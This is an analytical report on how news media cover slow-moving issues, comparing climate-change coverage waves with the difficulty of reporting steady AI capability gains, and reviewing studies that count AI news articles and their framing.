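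*New York Times* coverage of police use of deadly force surged in 2014, stayed high for a couple of years, and then returned to its earlier level. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* reports that Boydstun and three co-authors counted just over 100 articles a year in the decade before 2014, and 705 in 2014, when a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The count rose again to 1,525 in 2020, the year of George Floyd's death. Police in the United States killed more than 1,000 people a year throughout, so the number of deaths can't explain swings of that size.

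### Two waves of climate coverage

Climate change is the best-documented test of whether a slow risk keeps any of the attention it gains. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), based at the University of Colorado Boulder, counts articles that mention "climate change" or "global warming", and its worldwide series begins in 2004. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* lists the ten years with the most coverage out of the 22 to the end of 2025:

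| Years | Rank among the 22 years |
|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | All outside the top ten |
| 2007, 2008, 2009 | 5th, 9th, 6th |
| 2010–2018 | All outside the top ten |
| 2019, 2020, 2021 | 4th, 8th, 1st |
| 2022, 2023 | 2nd, 3rd |
| 2024, 2025 | 7th, 10th |

Coverage came in two waves, each lasting years, which is far longer than any media storm. A storm's half-life is therefore a poor guide to how long an issue will stay in the news. For nine years after the first wave, coverage stayed below its 2025 level. The second wave peaked in 2021, and by 2025 coverage was 38% below that peak and 14% below its 2024 level.

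The record up to 2025 mostly counts against a pure boom-and-bust account, in which coverage returns to its starting level after each boom. Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media attention for climate change around the world*, found that attention rose significantly across 27 countries between 1996 and 2010. Four years after its highest peak, coverage of climate change was still above its level in any year from 2010 to 2018. This fits Downs's fifth stage, in which attention to an issue fades but stays higher than it was before the issue was discovered.

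Baseline coverage rose for some years, but more recent figures make it unclear whether the rise will last. Quiet months are a better guide to the baseline than annual totals, which include spikes, and December 2025 ranked only 17th among the 22 Decembers in the worldwide series. According to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026), coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was 25% lower than in the same months of 2025. If coverage fell that much over the full year, it would be less than half its 2021 peak and possibly back within the range of the 2010s. The gap has been closing, though. MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reported a gap of 35% after five months, and coverage in August was only 2% lower than a year earlier.

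### Why climate coverage rises and falls

The climate itself explains little of the change in news coverage. It fell in 2025 even though the year was the third warmest on record. That year also brought destructive fires to Los Angeles, a heatwave that killed more than 24,000 people in Europe and severe floods in Southeast Asia, according to SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). North American coverage jumped 74% in January 2025, but the Los Angeles fires coincided with Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the announcement that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The monthly count doesn't show how much each contributed to the jump.

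In *What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?*, Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2014) used regression to estimate how far the weather and other possible causes accounted for changes in climate coverage. They measured the monthly share of articles about climate change in two leading newspapers in each of Australia, Germany and India from 1996 to 2010. In the European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage*, they concluded that politics drove coverage more than the weather, the climate or climate scientists' output did. Extreme weather did raise coverage in Germany, however.

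The COP30 climate summit, held in Brazil in November 2025, is a more recent example. Latin American coverage of climate change rose nearly 48% from October to November, according to MeCCO's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025). MeCCO's *The climate crisis intensifies* (2025) reports that worldwide coverage then fell 40% in December. Coverage did not spike in the United States, which sent no official delegation. Five leading newspapers there published 362 articles on climate change in November, fewer than in any earlier month of the year except May. A scheduled event seems to produce coverage mainly where politicians treat it as important.

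Some of the recent decline may come from how MeCCO counts. The journalist Chris Mooney pointed out in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025) that the raw totals aren't adjusted for shrinking newspapers. They also miss articles that discuss "net zero" or clean energy without using either search term. Schäfer told Mooney not to make too much of the fall, because coverage was still higher than before 2020. That is true for most earlier years, but MeCCO ranks 2025 below 2019 and all three years of the first wave. The decline is also smaller in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America.

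In a separate count, climate coverage on American television fell more steeply. Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025* reports that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast 8 hours and 25 minutes of climate coverage in 2025, down from 23 hours in 2022. Shrinking newspapers can't explain a drop in television coverage, so at least some of the decline in the United States is probably real.

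Editors' staffing decisions are probably part of the explanation. Mooney, who used to cover climate change for the *Washington Post*, attributes much of the earlier rise in American newspapers' climate coverage to deliberate investment by newsroom leaders. The *Post* and CBS have since cut their climate teams heavily, according to a white paper by the journalists' group Covering Climate Now, published in The Nation (2026). Reporters who cover a subject full time can write about it even when nothing dramatic happens. When an outlet reassigns them, its coverage depends more on disasters and summits.

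## What makes AI progress especially hard to notice and report?

AI progress is harder to see than climate change, which reporters can track with an official temperature record and readers can feel in a heatwave. Much AI progress happens in work that few people do, and people may get used to one improvement before the next arrives. Newsrooms also have few full-time AI reporters, and AI coverage relies heavily on the companies that make the products.

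### Gains in work few people do

In late 2024, several news outlets reported that AI progress was slowing. Lovely (2025) replied in the TIME magazine article *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress was continuing but had become harder for most people to see. On a test of very hard graduate-level science questions, the best model of June 2023 scored barely better than chance. OpenAI's o1 overtook human experts in September 2024, and in December o3 improved on o1's scores by another 10%. On a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

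Few readers do that kind of work, so few could see the gains for themselves. They did see chatbots invent facts and miscount the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that such errors would lead the public and policymakers to ignore the progress. He also described a common view in the AI world that the US government wouldn't require safeguards until a disaster or an alarming demonstration forced it to.

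TIME later removed the article's reference to a research paper that MIT had retracted. The test scores don't depend on that paper, but outsiders can't easily check claims about expert work, so this kind of progress is easy to exaggerate as well as to miss.

Part of Lovely's argument is now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two recent advances: computer-checked AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Hardly anyone can follow the mathematics, but both problems were already famous, so a reporter can explain why the results matter without understanding the details. Models also now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, so someone who gives one a spreadsheet to complete can see whether it finished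 the job.

Readers still see the result much more easily than the improvement that led to it. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capability index helps to explain why. Suppose a model's capability rises 14 points a year, and that the curve's steepness, a, is 0.3 (a value chosen for this example). The chance of solving one particular problem then changes like this:

| Year | Capability minus the problem's difficulty | Chance of solving it |
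|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28 | 0.02% |
| 2 | −14 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | +14 | 98.5% |
| 5 | +28 | 99.98% |

Even when AI capability rises by the same amount every year, someone who watches only a single problem sees almost no change, then a sudden breakthrough, then almost no change again. AI can look useless to a mathematician with a famous unsolved problem until shortly before it succeeds, though it may have been good enough two years ago for someone who wants a recipe.

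Most people have used AI for simple requests, such as asking for a recipe, and a better model often gives the same answer to those. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people using a system such as ChatGPT every week rose from 18% to 34% in a year across the countries it covers. The most common purpose was looking things up, which 24% did weekly, and most users were only occasional ones. The survey is more than a year old, though, and the spread of agents has probably increased the number of people who would notice an improvement.

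### Why simple mistakes mislead

Users notice mistakes more readily than gains, and a mistake on an easy task is poor evidence of what a model can do on a hard one. *Humanity's First Exam* is a useful test of this because its questions resemble the failures that people share online. Google researchers collected popular social media posts of AI models failing at elementary tasks, then wrote new questions and kept those that were simple, relatable and shocking to see a leading model get wrong. They also required that at least one of five models fail each question at least once in four tries. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

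The finished test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure requires a model to get all four versions in a family right on every one of four tries. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

Small error rates add up quickly over sixteen tries. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all sixteen tries right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had that single-try score, did so in 92.4% of families, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong every time.

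These figures don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already gotten wrong. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the sixteen-answer version, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

The errors mislead partly because people judge a model as they would judge a person, and an adult who couldn't count mugs in a picture would be unlikely to do advanced mathematics. But Kelly and colleagues found that people were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on those involving mathematics and following rules. Models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 98% on the mathematics and rule-following questions and 83% on the image questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models'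 wrong answers.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger weakness on other visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. The best model it tested, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, while three people averaged 96%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, though it had just set a record on Epoch AI's index. That summer, a reporter could truthfully have written either that the leading model failed at things almost anyone can do or that it was the most capable yet.

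Sharing distorts the picture further because hardly anyone posts a model's correct answers to easy questions. If a million people ask a model an easy question and it fails 2% of the time, there are 20,000 wrong answers that someone might post. If the model halved its error rate, there would still be 10,000, which is more than enough for people to keep sharing its mistakes as a joke.

*Humanity's First Exam* also gives an example of an incremental gain that is easy to miss. Between GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the single-try score rose by one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%. The consistency score rose by nine, from 83.4% to 92.4%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Someone who tried each model once would probably have missed the improvement, but it might have been decisive for a company that wanted to run a task thousands of times without checking each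 answer.

### How quickly people get used to change

Even a gain that people notice may soon seem normal. Some of the best evidence comes from a study of the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified posts about weather with a list of words, then counted them for each county and week.

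The researchers compared these counts with the county's temperatures at the same time of year over the previous 15 years, measured against its average for 1981 to 1990. Because some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since then, they could test whether the same unusual temperature drew fewer comments where people had already lived through several years of it. They allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

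People commented more on unusual temperatures, but the effect wore off. In the coldest part of the data, a cold spell was no longer remarkable in a county that had experienced similar ones for more than five years in a row. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Unusual heat lost its novelty even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

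To test whether people had stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People seem to have got used to the temperatures without finding them any more pleasant.

An editor who always compares a new model with the one from a year earlier is using a moving baseline, which makes a steady trend look the same size every year. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Projected temperatures rose a great deal over the century, but in an average of 26% of years they were lower than people would have expected.

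Applying the weather finding to AI is an inference, and applying it literally gives the wrong result. If people in late 2026 compared new models with those from two to eight years earlier (2018 to 2024), they would be astonished. If they do find new models unremarkable, their baseline must move much faster than it does for weather. With capability rising 14 points a year, the perceived gain would be 7 points with a six-month lag and 42 with a three-year lag. Measuring the lag for AI would take a separate study, since Moore and colleagues measured it for weather.

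Everyone experiences the weather, but a new model affects only those who use it. People also base their expectations of AI on promises as well as experience, so they may expect more than the technology can deliver and be disappointed even when a model improves a lot. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined coverage in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022 and found that they mentioned AI's shortcomings more often than any other drawback. Some articles complained that AI was delivering less than people had once expected.

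Moore and colleagues also cautioned that their results cover only average temperatures, and that people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and fires. If AI is similar, a serious accident would stay remarkable for longer than a series of higher scores.

### Few reporters and a ready-made story

An experienced reporter could correct for much of this by testing models, keeping the results and comparing them over time, but few reporters have the time. In about early 2025, Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and pays for them to work at news outlets, estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full time and roughly 100 more covered it part time. This is one insider's estimate, and his organisation exists to increase the number. The estimate is also nearly two years old, and newsrooms were already trying to expand their AI coverage,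 so the number is probably higher now. Even if it has risen fivefold, only about 100 full-time reporters would be covering AI companies, lawsuits, politics and science.

Other journalists cover AI as one of many topics. CNTI's *Integrating Emerging Technology in Newsrooms Must Preserve Journalistic Agency* draws on interviews with more than 70 people who work in news, mostly in the United States. Their newsrooms had shrunk, and they now covered wider beats and published faster.

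A company announcement gives a reporter the material for a story. The launch provides the news peg, an executive or company researcher supplies quotes, and the company provides a table of scores on benchmarks it chose. To write the story independently, the reporter would have to test the model or wait for someone else to do so. Outside results can change the story, as with GPT-6 Astra, which showed no gain on Artificial Analysis' index. But by the time those results arrive, the launch may no longer be news.

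Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* quotes Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina. "What is missing is follow-up reporting," she said, on questions such as whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. Reporters have often moved on to the next release before those questions can be answered.

The best-known measurement of the industry's influence, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2018) reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. It also reports that about a third of the sources came from industry,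 almost twice as many as from universities. The six outlets included the UK edition of the technology magazine *Wired* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, *Making Robots Public*, 2019), which may have slightly raised the share of product stories.

Quoting more academics would not necessarily make the coverage independent of industry. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain, and the 150 most cited in the United States, since 1980. The 16% with industry ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. More than half of the researchers in each country had never been mentioned.

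Academics with industry ties may attract reporters because they were already well known when companies hired them, rather than because of the ties themselves. Brennen and colleagues' interviews with journalists suggest how a few names come to dominate. Reporters on deadline go back to people who have given good quotes before. Some also reuse quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a researcher who appears in one story is likely to appear in several more.

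These figures predate the chatbot boom, but later research is mostly consistent with them. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a Canadian study that found that coverage included few critical voices and tended to treat AI as business news. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found growing coverage with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Dodds and colleagues, in *AI hype in journalism*, describe how reporters had quoted mainly government officials on automation but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI".

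People who want more critical coverage have interests of their own. A Semafor article excerpted in Talking Biz News' *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* says AI's critics have funded much of the reporting on it. One company complained privately to NBC News that Tarbell had paid the reporter who wrote a story. Such funding can pay for reporters newsrooms can't afford, but it also gives companies a way to dismiss those reporters' work.

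### Hype and neglect

Critics disagree about whether the press makes too much or too little of AI. Pulitzer Center (2025) blames industry and the media for stressing AI's "revolutionary powers" without examining its consequences or whether it works. Lovely, by contrast, thinks the public hears too little about how fast AI is improving.

The same article can exaggerate a product and leave out the trend. Suppose a report on a new model repeats the company's claim that it will transform office work, but doesn't compare it with the model from a year earlier. An independent test, repeated on older models, would help with both problems.

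The charge of hype is weaker than it sounds, at least for some newspapers. In the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues read, from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, hype was rare. Disappointment was more common, though most articles contained neither. The tone varied greatly with the people quoted:

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
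|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Some of the causation is probably reversed, because a reporter planning a critical article will look for critics to quote. Still, the pattern is consistent with the concern about sourcing.

The articles' focus on the present matters more for the pace of AI. Ninety percent of them covered what AI products could do at the time and hardly ever mentioned superintelligence or a threat to humanity's existence. The sample ends in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The journalism was fairly careful, but readers would have learned little from it about how quickly things were about to change. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since many predictions about AI have been wrong and the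 reporters had good reason to distrust them.

Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, whom Straight Arrow also interviewed, thinks the press should focus on what is possible now rather than on hypotheticals. That is sensible protection against sales talk, but a reporter who follows the advice too strictly would also leave out how much models have improved over the past two years, which isn't hypothetical.

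The same gap can exist in coverage that takes AI very seriously. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen. They analysed AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the first months of excitement about ChatGPT. All three reported on struggles over AI between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit conclude that the coverage went beyond hype and shared a sense of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI was bound to change society but nobody could know how.

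A reader could come away from such coverage alarmed, and well informed about who was arguing with whom, without knowing whether AI had improved a little or a lot in the previous year. The study wasn't designed to measure how often the newspapers compared new models with older ones, but it does show that critical reporting and reporting on pace are different things. Magalhães argues that journalists served the technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. But AI could be inevitable and still progress at almost any speed, and giving those people more space would make the coverage more critical without telling readers how fast the models were improving.

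## What do counts of AI coverage show?

AI coverage has grown enormously since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to every count that spans that date. It is much harder to tell from these counts whether readers now hear more about how fast AI is improving, because most researchers count articles by keyword, which can't pick out the articles about the pace of improvement.

### How much coverage grew

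AI coverage surged once before chatbots. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of the years 1991 to 2018 in which about 40% of all mentions of AI came in the final year. It also cites a study that found coverage in quality English-language outlets declined after 2018.

One study covers the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers used Google to find articles on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, leaving out sites that require a subscription. Their sample of 5,846 articles averaged 132 a month before the launch and 842 a month afterwards, a 6.4-fold rise. The paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold, but the monthly figures don't support that.

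Google may favour newer pages, which would exaggerate the increase. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from the first six months, which looks suspiciously low. But coverage also rose more than sixfold at Forbes, which had the most AI coverage before the launch, so the result doesn't depend on sites that had published little or nothing about AI.

Coverage of most events fades quickly, so a single launch is unlikely to explain six busy months. Either later events kept adding coverage or the baseline rose, and a longer record points to a higher baseline. Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* and found 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word for risk, such as "threat" or "worry". Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, and most sharply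 after 2022.

That is a 25-fold rise, but many of these articles aren't about AI risk. A report on Harvard's endowment qualified because it mentioned threats to university funding and, separately, the "beneficial use of artificial intelligence". Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 topics, then checked the 20 most typical articles in each. Across all topics, 165 of the 360 articles checked (46%) discussed a harm from AI.

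Those 360 articles weren't a random sample, so the 46% can't reliably be applied to the whole newspaper. If it did hold for 2025, the true share that year would be about 3.5%, still 11 times the unadjusted figure for 2016. So the growth is probably real, though some of it may come from business stories that now mention AI in passing.

AI coverage can fall for months even while it rises over the long term. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 news headlines about AI from August 2024 to July 2025. The number of headlines peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, then gradually declined by mid-2025. Most headlines were neutral, 18.3% were positive and 5.1% were negative.

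### What the spikes followed

Another large dataset covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, collected 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023. They used software to group the articles into 100 clusters, then sorted the clusters by hand into ten topics. The largest topic was companies' development of the technology (19% of articles), followed by regulation and security (16%).

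Articles about companies' technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023. Google had introduced its Bard chatbot on 6 February, and Microsoft had launched an AI version of its Bing search engine the next day. Articles about regulation and security peaked in the week of 7 May, just after technology executives met officials at the White House. Xian and colleagues say only that these events may be related to the spikes.

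They are right to be cautious, because it is easy to find an event near any spike. If something newsworthy happened in AI in three weeks out of four, a week picked at random would have a 75% chance of containing an event. Including the week before would raise the chance to 94%.

Shen's approach is more convincing because it starts with the articles. Shen identified the articles that contributed most to each prominent peak in news about AI and misinformation. They covered topics such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, a White House executive order and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. This ties the peaks to dated political events, but the approach doesn't show how many equally important events produced no peak.

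The headline study can be roughly compared with Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, which has entries in five of the study's twelve months (September and December 2024, and March, April and June 2025). Neither peak in the headlines came in one of those months. But two months picked at random would both miss the records about a third of the time, and a model released in December could still have been in the news in January. So this is only a hint that coverage follows something other than benchmark progress.

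### Did releases change the tone?

A better test is to list releases and check what happened after each one. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, does this with 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The three releases are OpenAI's GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Software scored how positive each article's language was and whether its words about the future were more hopeful or more fearful.

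Paluch compared the daily trend in these scores during the 30 days before each release with the trend during the 30 days after. Of the six tests, two for each of the three releases, only one showed a reliable change: articles became more negative after GPT-3. That change may have little to do with the model, because police killed George Floyd three days before GPT-3 came out and the pandemic was a few months old.

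The overall result for ChatGPT combines opposite shifts in tone. After its release, the trend became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones. Over the seven years, tone became slightly more negative everywhere, while language about the future became slightly more hopeful. Both changes were tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations a year.

Paluch's results are decent evidence against the idea that each big release changes how journalists write about AI, but they don't measure how much journalists write. An outlet could publish six times as many articles in the same tone, and the tests would show no change. They could also miss a sudden jump in tone if the daily trend then continued as before.

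The thesis also includes only articles that contain the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". It probably misses few stories that mention ChatGPT but never AI, since Ryazanov and colleagues found 209 of these among 6,055 articles. It probably misses more stories that use only the abbreviation "AI", especially in recent years.

### How much of the coverage concerns risk

In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample of AI coverage, the share of articles with some language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT launched. Two coders read 400 sentences containing such language and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. The increase came mostly from stories about misuse, such as fraud, and from warnings that named no particular harm.

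Artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, follows a different pattern. The number of articles on these sites mentioning it rose nearly sevenfold, from 15 to 100, but its share of AI coverage stayed at about 1.9% because AI coverage as a whole grew at about the same rate.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured how often existential risk and other harms appeared in English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the harms in each article and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% included a societal one, such as job losses or political deception, and 32.9% a legal or rights-related one, such as a breach of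 privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, and environmental harm in 1.86%.

The 7.24% is a share of articles about harm, not of all AI coverage. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers retrieved. The category is also fairly broad, covering extinction, loss of control over AI, and conflict between AI's aims and human interests. GPT-4o's sorting was rough. The researchers kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the harms that human coders had identified, and in some of those, more than a third of its labels disagreed with the coders'.

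The same three researchers made a narrower comparison in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 12,385 articles from six countries about AI harms and uses seven categories of risk from a list that MIT researchers maintain. The table gives four of the most common categories. An article can count in more than one column.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
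|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Economic, social and environmental harm received the most coverage in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use received the most in the other four countries. Privacy and security ranked second to last overall. The risk of people relying on AI too much or losing control over their own decisions received the least coverage.

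The category closest to alignment, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, and less often elsewhere. These percentages don't measure the share of stories about alignment, because the category also includes ordinary unreliability. Left-leaning American outlets wrote mainly about systems that lacked ability or had weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and loss of control. The two studies use the same news database and cover the same period, so neither independently confirms the other.

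Safety coverage appears lower in the *Wall Street Journal* data. Shen matched 14 topics from the newspaper to the same MIT list, and none was close enough to the system-safety category to receive any weight in it. The newspaper did publish safety stories, including one about a leading AI scientist's fear of human extinction, but there were apparently too few, or they were too mixed with other subjects, to form their own topic.

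### Counting incidents instead of articles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors reports of harm from AI and of events that could have led to it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Fifty articles about one accident therefore count as a single incident, so the monitor is a poor measure of how much coverage an event gets but a better measure of how many different events make the news.

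The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy, health and synthetic media (images, audio or video made with AI). Some themes grew as a share of the coverage, some came and went, and some declined.

A theme's share of coverage may fall even as the number of reports about it rises. Suppose that reports of incidents double from 100 to 200 a month while one theme's share falls from 20% to 15%. Reports on that theme would rise from 20 to 30 a month. Its share would have fallen because coverage of other subjects grew faster, not because journalists had lost interest in it.

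The choice of denominator can also make a trend disappear. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incident reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports contributed by volunteers, rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, the year's total had passed that of 2024. The OECD monitor's team also found a rising number of incidents, but incidents stayed stable as a share of all the AI-related events in its data.

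A stable share could mean that harm has grown in step with the use of AI. It could equally mean that editors give bad news a fairly constant share of their AI coverage, whatever happens in the world. The data can't show which explanation is right, because both collections depend on news reports. Researchers who tested theories of news values had the same difficulty.

### How counting goes wrong

Some of what researchers count as news is advertising. The 24,827 articles that Xian and colleagues collected include 1,921 items from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire, two services that distribute companies' press releases. Together these make up 12% of the collection and about 39% of the group labelled "US local and specialized news". PR Newswire alone supplied about twice as many items as the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and the *New York Times* combined, partly because the researchers'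 university lacked full access to a database of major American dailies.

This goes beyond the usual worry about reporters relying on industry sources, since no reporter was involved. Companies issue press releases when they have something to announce, so a collection full of press releases will show coverage following announcements even if journalists ignored all of them. Press releases are also upbeat, and Xian and colleagues suggest that they may help explain why this group of outlets was the most positive about AI.

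The definition of a news outlet can change the total number of articles fivefold. For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues began with links to 1,218,058 online articles. To remove corporate and technical blogs, they kept only links from a list of national news outlets, which left 235,636. This filter probably removed some local and specialist journalism too. They then lost most of the remaining articles because of paywalls, dead links or the lack of a political rating for the outlet, so the final sample leans towards news that is free to read. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample does too, but Shen's comes from a single newspaper that charges for access.

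Search words can bring in irrelevant articles and miss relevant ones. A search for PaLM, a former Google model, also finds articles about palm trees, so Xian and colleagues required the company's name to appear as well. That step, together with removing duplicates and articles in other languages, cut their collection from 38,199 articles to 24,827. Shen left out "LLM", the usual abbreviation for a large language model, because it is also a law degree. Ryazanov and colleagues' searches returned 15,539 articles, of which 4,827 were duplicates or near-duplicates and another 4,525 never mentioned AI in their text. The number of search results was therefore more than two and a half times the number of distinct articles that mentioned AI.

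A fixed list of search terms also goes out of date. A reporter in 2018 might have written about "machine learning", while one today may give only a product's name and assume readers know it. A search for the older term would miss the newer article and wrongly show a decline in coverage.

Raw counts also ignore how much an outlet publishes in total. If a site doubles its output and its AI stories double too, the count rises by 100% but AI is no more prominent. At a shrinking newspaper, the count can fall even if AI's share of coverage stays the same. Of the studies here that measure volume, only Shen's divides by everything the outlet published.

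Google Trends, which people often use as a quick substitute for counting news stories, measures how often people search for a term, on a scale where 100 is the busiest point in the chosen period. A jump might come from a big story, students discovering a chatbot, or a change in how Google collects its data, and the chart doesn't show which. Ryazanov and colleagues used it sensibly, to show that searches for AI rose at about the same time as their count of articles.

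### Which of the three claims can the counts test?

The first claim from the opening, that small gains get few stories, is untested. None of these studies compares the number of articles about a model with the size of its improvement. A researcher could count the articles about each model on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models in the month after its release, and check whether a six-point gain drew more articles than a two-point one.

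The counts are only indirect evidence for or against the second claim, that stories fade quickly. Interest in AI as a whole clearly hasn't faded. Coverage stayed high for six months after ChatGPT's release, and AI's share of *Wall Street Journal* coverage was far higher in 2025 than before 2022. But total coverage could stay high even if each story lasted only a week. Testing the claim would require tracking coverage of particular capability gains, which these datasets don't separate from other AI coverage.

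The counts come closest to testing the third claim, that coverage follows events rather than the trend. The February and May peaks of 2023 fit this claim, as do the political events behind Shen's peaks. The claim would be wrong if stories about the pace of AI kept appearing in months without major events, but no study here isolates stories about capability trends. The nearest categories are companies' technology, artificial general intelligence and system safety. Each would include many articles that don't compare a model with an older one, and would miss some that do.

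A person or a model would have to read the articles to determine whether each one reports how fast AI has been improving. Using a model now looks practical. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sorting of harms in the six-country study with their own, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A similar check could show whether a model can also answer this question reliably.

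## Which AI advances became major news, and which did not?

This section compares five cases from December 2024 to November 2026, because a count of thousands of articles can't show why editors covered one AI advance and passed over another. Three were new models: OpenAI's o3, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The other two were METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Gains in points in the table are measured on Epoch AI's capability index.

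| Announcement | Technical gain | Peg | Conflict or surprise | What a lay reader could grasp | Known coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | 4.4 points above o1, once released | Company announcement | High scores amid reports of a slowdown | Little beyond percentages on specialist tests | Some same-day reports, no count |
| R1, January 2025 | Roughly level with o1, no record | Fall in technology shares | US-China rivalry, low cost | A cheap Chinese rival and a market crash | About 70,000 mentions, by one firm's count |
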